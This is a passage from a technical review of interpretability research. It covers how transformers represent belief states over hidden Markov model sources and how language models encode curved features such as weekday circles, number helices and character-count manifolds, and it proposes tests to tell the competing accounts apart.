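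Training networks of several depths on the same data would test Isobe and colleagues' explanation of the escape near the output. Their theory predicts that extra layers lengthen the clustered middle phase, while the final phase keeps the same number of layers. If the final phase took up a fixed share of the depth, such as the last quarter of both a 12-layer and a 48-layer model, their explanation would be wrong for those networks.

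## Belief states and their geometry across the context

The continuous models above describe how a vector changes from layer to layer. We can also track how it changes at one layer with each new token. If a source with hidden states generates the tokens, an optimal predictor must track its belief state, the probability distribution over those hidden states given the tokens so far.

### One belief update with three hidden states

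A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random source with a set of hidden states. At each step it moves to a state, with probabilities that depend only on its current one, and emits a token. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For each token x, a matrix Tₓ holds the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing x changes it to

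η′ = η Tₓ / (η Tₓ 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x, so this is Bayes' rule.

Many of the experiments use a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens 0, 1 and 2, one matched to each state. In one common version, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matched to its new state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2.

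An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees a 0 has the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next token is 1, the update works as follows:

1. Allow for a possible move. Each probability p becomes 0.15 + 0.55p, which gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26).
2. Multiply by the probability that each state emits a 1, which gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052).
3. Divide by the sum, 0.304, which gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

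If the tokens had come in the order 1, 0, the belief would be (0.51, 0.32, 0.17). More recent tokens count for more.

### Why the shape is known in advance

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller one inside it. The first step shrinks it towards the center, and the other two pull it towards the token's corner. With three possible tokens, the belief lies in one of three smaller triangles after one token, one of nine after two, and so on. The first three overlap and cover less than 67% of the original area, and each further token removes at least a tenth of the remaining area. In the limit, the remaining points have zero area and form a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself, one for each possible latest token.

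Some sources produce belief states that do not form a fractal. If Mess3 moved to all three states with equal probability, earlier tokens would carry no information about the current state, so only three beliefs would be possible after the first token.

Anyone who knows the source can therefore calculate the shape, and which point each context belongs at, before inspecting a network. The theory predicts only that some matrix W and constant c turn each activation a into the correct belief, Wa + c. It doesn't specify where the triangle lies in activation space or how it is stretched.

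### The first experiments

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted such a map to the 64 dimensions of its final layer. The fractal appeared, and it became sharper during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the fit put every activation near the center of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

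Mess3 is an easy case, however. If p is the probability of state 0, the next token is 0 with probability 0.26 + 0.22p. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and any network that predicts well must contain those probabilities in some form.

A source called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, is a harder test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. These distances correlated with the true distances between the belief states with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for their correlation with the distances between next-token probabilities. The network had kept information that matters only for predicting tokens after the next one.

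The RRXOR geometry, though, appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers, which also gave the regression more input variables. They expected the final layer to lack it, because the network can discard distinctions there that don't affect the next token. They also cite a transformer built by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require linear belief geometry, and expecting it in a trained network is a bridging assumption about what training produces.

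### What attention can compute in parallel

Bayes' rule needs the previous belief before it can produce the next one. An attention layer processes all positions at once and adds up contributions from individual tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum should look like. Their constrained belief at position d starts from the belief without any context and adds the correction that each token would justify on its own:

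P(S_d) + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − P(S_d)]

S_d is the hidden state at position d, and zₛ is the token at position s. In the Mess3 example, the correction for a 0 token is (0.27, −0.13, −0.13), and it is multiplied by 0.55 with each later token.

| Tokens | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| 0, 1 | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| long run of 0s | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

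In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activations between attention and the MLP formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs, and the activations after the MLP formed the exact fractal. As the formula requires, the attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present, and they were multiplied by about 1 − 3x with each position further back, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. The match was close when states emitted their own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and it worsened outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open how the MLP turns the constrained fractal into the exact one.

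The riskiest prediction concerns sources with x above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token's correction changes sign at every step. One head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did perform worse on these sources. In models with two heads, one attended to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances, and their value vectors pointed in opposite directions.

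On this account, a one-layer transformer computes the belief state at each position from the tokens in the context, rather than by updating the belief state from the previous position.

### Five sources in ten dimensions

Real text depends on many things at once, and a joint belief about all of them could need an enormous space. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with five independent sources, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, whose state is a point in a disk instead of a triangle. Each token was a number from 0 to 431 that encoded one output from every source, and the network got no information about how to split it into those outputs.

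Each of the five sources has a three-dimensional state, so the joint space has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, or 242 after normalization. Because the sources are independent, their joint probabilities are products of the individual ones. If one source is in a certain state with probability 0.6 and another is in a certain state with probability 0.5, the probability of both is 0.3. The network can therefore store the five beliefs separately, in two dimensions each and ten in total, without losing information.

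To distinguish the two options, Shai and colleagues counted the principal components that explained 95% of the variance in the final layer. The joint representation would need 135 and the factored one 10. The trained network needed 11, down from about 100 before training. This network was only 120 dimensions wide, so it could not have held the full joint space, but networks of up to 480 dimensions also learned the factored form. The researchers then varied one source at a time. The dimensions used by each of the five sources added up to 14, and the sources together took up 12, so their subspaces were nearly orthogonal.

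The output layer may encourage this arrangement. Each token's probability is the product of five probabilities, and softmax turns sums into products, so the final vector only has to supply a sum of five log-probability terms, which needs at most 12 dimensions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trained token embeddings, at the network's input, also had only about 12 important dimensions.

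Beliefs about sources can stay separate even when the sources influence each other. Shai and colleagues arranged the five sources in a chain, so that each source's behavior depended on the outputs of those before it. Because the tokens reveal these outputs, the joint belief is still the product of the beliefs about each source, and the network used 10 dimensions.

Noise breaks the factorization when it sometimes replaces the real token with a random one. The observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine, and each token is evidence about either all five sources or none, so beliefs about the sources become correlated. At every noise level, up to 50% random tokens, the networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They expanded later, but only slightly when at most 5% of tokens were random. Shai and colleagues see this as a built-in bias toward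 factoring, even when it makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

### Interacting agents and belief patching

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the theory to two agents with hidden states, each of which receives the other's output as its input. They proved that an observer who sees both outputs, and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents, can keep tracking them separately.

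Hiding one agent's outputs should then increase the number of dimensions in the representation, even though the network has less to predict. In one family of processes, the exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions with both outputs visible and about 22 with one hidden. The trained networks needed 16 on average with both visible, and 28 or 27 with one hidden. The number rose in all ten comparisons only when Ehrlich and colleagues counted the components needed to explain 95% or more of the variance. At 80%, there was no consistent difference.

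They also tested whether the network uses its beliefs, with an intervention they call belief patching:

1. Fit a linear map from the true beliefs to the final-layer activations, with a separate matrix for each agent.
2. Take the belief about one agent from another sequence, and use that agent's matrix to add the difference to the activation.
3. Compare the network's new prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives for this mixture of old and new beliefs.

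For a Mess3 agent paired with a two-state one, patching closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the target, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Partial changes in belief also moved the prediction by about the right amount.

A probe maps activations to beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues found that probes sometimes relied on low-variance activation directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output. Successful patching depended on fitting the map the other way, from beliefs to activations.

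Patching worked less well when one agent was a simple nonunifilar source, a two-state source in which one of the two tokens always signals the same transition. It closed between 69% and 90% of the gap to the target prediction in three of the four cases. In the fourth, for reasons not yet known, it left the prediction 41% further from the target than no edit did.

Even the successful patches test only the last step of the computation, because they are applied after the final layer, where only normalization and the output matrix remain. They show that the output depends on the belief as Bayes' rule requires, but give no evidence about how the network computes that belief.

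### What a probe finds before training

When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the roles of the two agents, a linear fit recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 even before the network was trained. Tokens remain distinguishable in a network with random weights, and the most recent ones determine most of the belief. In the Mess3 example, each token's correction to the belief shrinks to 0.55 of its size with every step, so its contribution to the variance shrinks to about 0.3 of its size. If we treat the tokens as independent, the latest one accounts for about 70% of the variance and the latest two for 91%.

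An R² of 0.83 or even 0.9 is therefore not evidence of learned belief tracking. The improvement during training is better evidence. In this experiment, R² rose to at least 0.998, so the unexplained share of variance fell from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%.

Training doesn't always bring such an improvement. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and varied how much the tokens revealed about the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But their average KL divergence was about the same for trained and untrained networks. It was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones when the tokens revealed most, and 0.025 for both at the middle level. A probe given only the last four tokens did at least as well.

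These networks stopped training within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss, whereas those of Ehrlich and colleagues mostly came within 0.005. The difference matters most at the level where tokens carried the least information about the hidden state. Even knowing that state exactly would improve the loss by less than 0.02 nats over using overall token frequencies. A network that ignored the context could therefore have met the stopping threshold, so the failure to find learned beliefs at this level is weak evidence that networks can't learn them. At the other two levels, longer training might have produced the geometry, but nobody has checked.

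Abdullah X also sorted the activations into four clusters and estimated how often the network moved from one cluster to another. These estimates were clearly closer to the HMM's true transition probabilities for trained networks than for untrained ones only at the middle level, where the errors were 0.221 and 0.271 respectively.

### Searching for belief simplices in a language model

Nobody knows the hidden states behind natural text, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs and fit a map to them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) instead looks for a triangle or larger simplex with one corner per hidden state. Levinson took an SAE with 16,384 latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, grouped latents whose directions share a low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a simplex to each group's activity. Thirteen groups looked promising, as did three control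 groups of randomly chosen latents.

Several latents can cover different parts of a triangle without representing a mixture of states, so Levinson tested whether a position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the controls did.

This is weaker evidence for beliefs than it seems. A position in a triangle is two numbers, so it has an advantage over any single latent even if it doesn't represent probabilities. The controls should share that advantage, but there were only three. Two of them had 47 and 51 latents, compared with at most 26 in the real groups, so their best latent came from a larger pool and was harder to outperform. A fairer test would compare the position with the best pair of latents, in groups of equal size.

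Only one group also responded well to steering. Its six latents seem to distinguish first-person, second-person and third-person text. Pushing activations towards a corner of the simplex produced matching text with a score of 0.42, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for the controls. But another language model could rarely recognize the second-person corner's text. The simplex predicted better than the best single latent near the corners, but worse in the interior, where a mixture should matter most.

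The general claim that language models track beliefs also rules out very little unless the hidden states are known. Shai and colleagues point out that an HMM with infinitely many states can describe any set of token sequences. To test the claim, researchers must first specify the hidden states and their transition probabilities. They could start with artificial documents that switch between a few known sources at known rates, and check whether a pretrained model's activations follow the calculated beliefs.

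### Results that would refute the account

If a network predicted almost optimally but we could not recover the beliefs linearly from any layer or combination of layers, that would count against the account by refuting its assumption that training produces linear belief geometry. The network could still store its beliefs nonlinearly, as the hand-built RRXOR transformer does.

If a probe recovered belief states no better from a well-trained network than from an untrained copy, its fit would reflect the input and the architecture rather than anything learned. The comparison has to use the same probe and data for both networks, and it is most informative for sources like RRXOR, where the next-token probabilities don't determine the belief state.

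Patching could fail even when recovery is excellent. If replacing a belief produced a prediction different from the one Bayes' rule gives, the network would not be using that representation as a belief. The result with the simple nonunifilar source is already a failure of this kind, unless a better map from beliefs to activations produces the correct predictions.

Researchers could also patch the updating process. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, they could replace the value vector of an early 0 with that of a 1 at the same position and leave everything else unchanged. If Piotrowski and colleagues are right, the predictions at all later positions should match those that Bayes' rule gives for the sequence with the 1 in place of the 0.

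## Curved features as a test between the models

Researchers could calculate the belief-state fractals in advance, but in language models they have usually found a curve first and explained it afterwards. The formal models explain such curves differently, so researchers can compare what each model rules out.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. Each circle is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane.

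To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the angle determined which day the model used as the starting point.

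### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models by a line combined with four circles:

h(a) = C (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

The matrix C maps these nine functions into the residual stream. The resulting curve, called a generalized helix, is one-dimensional because only a varies. It spans eight dimensions rather than nine because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a.

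They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, its first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But on three of the six tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the helix may not be the whole representation.

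Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the language models add numbers by adding angles. This suggests that a model could find the month six months after August by rotating around a circle of months. August is at 240°, and adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the angle of February.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using number features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and converts 14 to February in later layers. To distinguish the two procedures, they copied the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. Rotating the month circle would not have supplied the number 14. The model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The addition happens at layer 18 at the last token, but probes could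 not reliably find the month circle there before layers 22 to 25.

This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which changed the token that names the month. At that token, the circle stores which month it is. The model uses the circle, but not for the calculation its shape suggests.

### Counting characters in a line

To continue text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input consists of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting one-dimensional curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. Ten sparse dictionary features cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and for most counts, two are active.

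Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the model had to decide whether "aluminum" still fit on a line with 42 characters. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed that decision.

An attention head compares the count with the line width, which lies on its own curve. The head's query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The highest cosine similarity between points on the two curves is about 0.25 in the residual stream, but almost 1 after the rotation. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. If the count lay on a straight line, the matrices could only multiply count and width, and the product has no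 peak where the two match.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. Three dimensions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance, and the count was easiest to read at layers 3 to 18, later than in Claude. T-Tech made no interventions. All the lines in its test were 150 characters wide, so the number of characters used determined the number remaining, and the curve could represent either.

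*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) questions the curve's exact shape. An idealized helix fit the curve in a language model with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's three dimensions had little effect on line breaks within the shorter range, so the model could place those breaks without these dimensions.

### Twelve on/off features around a circle

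Suppose a network represents the months with 12 Boolean features. Each covers a 30° arc of a circle, and its direction points to the middle of the arc. This fixes the dot products between the directions:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

Although neighboring directions overlap strongly, the total squared overlap is 60, which equals the interference floor for 12 directions in a plane. A gate that turns on when its readout exceeds cos 15°, or about 0.97, responds to only one arc of the circle. But if January and March are both on, their readouts are 1.5 each and February's is 1.73, so February's gate turns on as well. Boolean features can therefore tile a circle only if no two of them are on together.

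The tiling also predicts that the network's behavior stays constant within an arc and jumps at its edge, but only if the features cannot vary in strength. If they can, a strength of 0.52 on each of two neighboring directions gives exactly the point halfway between them on the circle. An SAE with 12 latents can then reconstruct the whole circle without error, so a good reconstruction does not show whether the network has 12 features or one.

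In Claude, the similarity between the directions of the counting features falls from positive to negative with distance, as in the table, but then becomes positive again. Twelve directions spread once around a plane cannot produce this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They reproduce it in a toy model that begins with 150 directions around a circle, each similar to its neighbors and orthogonal to the rest. Keeping only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities introduces ripples in them.

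Angles are also an unreliable way to find the latents that belong to one curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined three latents each for colors, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. The angles between the latents' directions did not reveal the three groups, but statistics on which latents were active together did.

### Variables, quadratic forms and flows

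Neither a RASP program nor a threshold circuit determines whether the 12 months lie on a circle, at right angles or anywhere else. Histograms and belief states that map linearly to activations are more specific, because they require a mixture of two months to lie on the straight line between their points rather than on the arc.

Quadratic forms describe circles directly. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the circle's plane, then

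(v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)² = r²

holds at every point of a circle with radius r around the origin. The left side is a quadratic form of rank 2, and a sphere needs rank 3. The addition of angles is quadratic too, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, so a bilinear layer can do it exactly. But nothing in the algebra of tensor networks implies that a network will arrange months or numbers in circles.

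*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* uses this algebra to search for curved features without knowing the concept in advance. Instead of the activation x, a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs all pairwise products of x's coordinates, the matrix xxᵀ, from quadratic forms. Its authors, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, compared three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5:

- "Atomic" latents have rank 1 and reconstructed worst.
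- "Composite" latents combine a few rank-1 forms and did better. Five dimensions captured most of these latents well.
- "Quadratic" latents may have any rank. They reconstructed best, but most had a high rank, which makes them hard to interpret.

The overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% between autoencoders trained with similar sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50% across penalties, which makes it risky to treat them as the model's features. The results also include no interventions, so they do not show that Qwen uses the shapes.

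The rank-2 quadratic latent above has the same value all around the circle, so it can detect that a token names a month but not which month. Identifying the month requires the coordinates v₁ · x and v₂ · x. Even the full matrix xxᵀ is the same for x and −x, so it cannot distinguish January from July if the circle is centered on the origin and nothing else is active.

Dynamical accounts predict a curve only after someone specifies the forces or the data source. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbors on either side and repels all others. The points settle into a rippled curve like the one in Claude. With attraction alone, as in the particle model of attention, the points would tend to collapse to a single point. The simulation explains why ripples are a natural solution, but its six dimensions and attraction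 range came from measurements of Claude.

### One feature or many?

The best argument for treating a curve as one feature comes from the line-break head, where a single rotation matches every count to its width. Describing the same operation through separate features requires listing the interactions between ten counting features and those for line width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra effort a "complexity tax". Bhalla and colleagues likewise argue that geometric objects should be the units of interpretability. The SAEs they trained on Llama needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions, and single latents covered only fragments of it. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature into several latents.

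Steering seems to support this view. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it along a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

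However, the straight line would also fail if there were many separate features, so its failure does not distinguish them from a single feature. In the example with 12 arcs, the midpoint of the line from January to May has length 0.5, so none of the gates turns on there.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) provide the strongest evidence for many features. They moved activations around the same kind of curve in the same model, but at layer 2, and measured the effect in later layers. The model's response hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as expected if the days are separate states. Smooth changes at layer 28 do not show that earlier layers use the values in between, because layer 28 is close to the output, where a mixture of two days' activations translates fairly directly into a mixture of two answers.

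They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate direction for time changed it by one to two hours.
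- **Uncertainty.** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday", an even mixture of the two days would point towards Tuesday. Instead, activations stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the center.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, context mostly shifted all seven days together. After subtracting this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

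The uncertainty result is also weak evidence against a linear belief state or a histogram over days in this plane. The evidence is weak because the sentences describe how often something happens, and the model doesn't have to be uncertain about that.

Days of the week are a favorable case for separate states because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Low sensitivity near the days could also reflect a general attraction towards natural activations, which also complicates the evidence for error correction. For days of the week in early layers, seven states now fit the evidence better than a continuous variable does. This does not extend to character counts, where ten broad features cover 150 values that all occur in real text.

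### Measurements between the dictionary directions

In the line-break task, even a continuous character count produces a sudden change in output, because the next word either fits on the line or does not. Sweeping the count in a single prompt therefore cannot show whether the model uses a continuous count or ten on/off features. Researchers could repeat the sweep with next words of different lengths, changing the count in an early layer each time. If the count is continuous, the model should break the line one character earlier for each extra character in the word. If the model uses on/off features, the switching points should bunch at the edges of the features' ranges. Probes in Claude recover the count with a typical error of about five characters, so the test would need averages over many texts.

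Temperature and color would be better subjects than weekdays because they have real intermediate values. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth changes in output when they steered between such values. In a stricter test, researchers would place activations between two dictionary directions in an early layer, then check whether the model gives the intermediate answer and whether inputs with that intermediate value produce activations in the same place. As a control, they could fit an equally smooth curve through the same points in shuffled order.

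These tests can rule out on/off features, but they cannot always distinguish one curve from several graded features. If the graded features reproduce every point on the curve and later layers read them linearly, the two descriptions make identical predictions, so no intervention can favor one over the other and the choice depends on which is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions for the character count.

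### Shapes predicted and shapes fitted

Formal models predicted few of these curves. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 after seeing them in GPT-J's activations, and added 100 partly because people count in base 10. Their helix still correctly predicted the positions of numbers left out of the fitting, a test that a flexible fit could have failed. The idealized helix for character counts fit much less well over a wider range.

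Gurnee and colleagues report that Chris Olah predicted ripples in such curves before another researcher found them in an image model. After finding one attention head that detects the end of a line, they also correctly predicted that there must be others. An attention head's output is a linear combination of its inputs, so one head cannot add much curvature.

Of the models compared here, only the belief-state model predicts a feature's complete shape, and only when the process that generates the data is known. The Boolean model predicts steps, and the histogram model predicts straight lines between values. Both predictions are falsifiable, and the weekday experiments have already tested them. The quadratic model can describe a circle after someone has found it, but finding a circle is not evidence that the network computes with quadratic forms.
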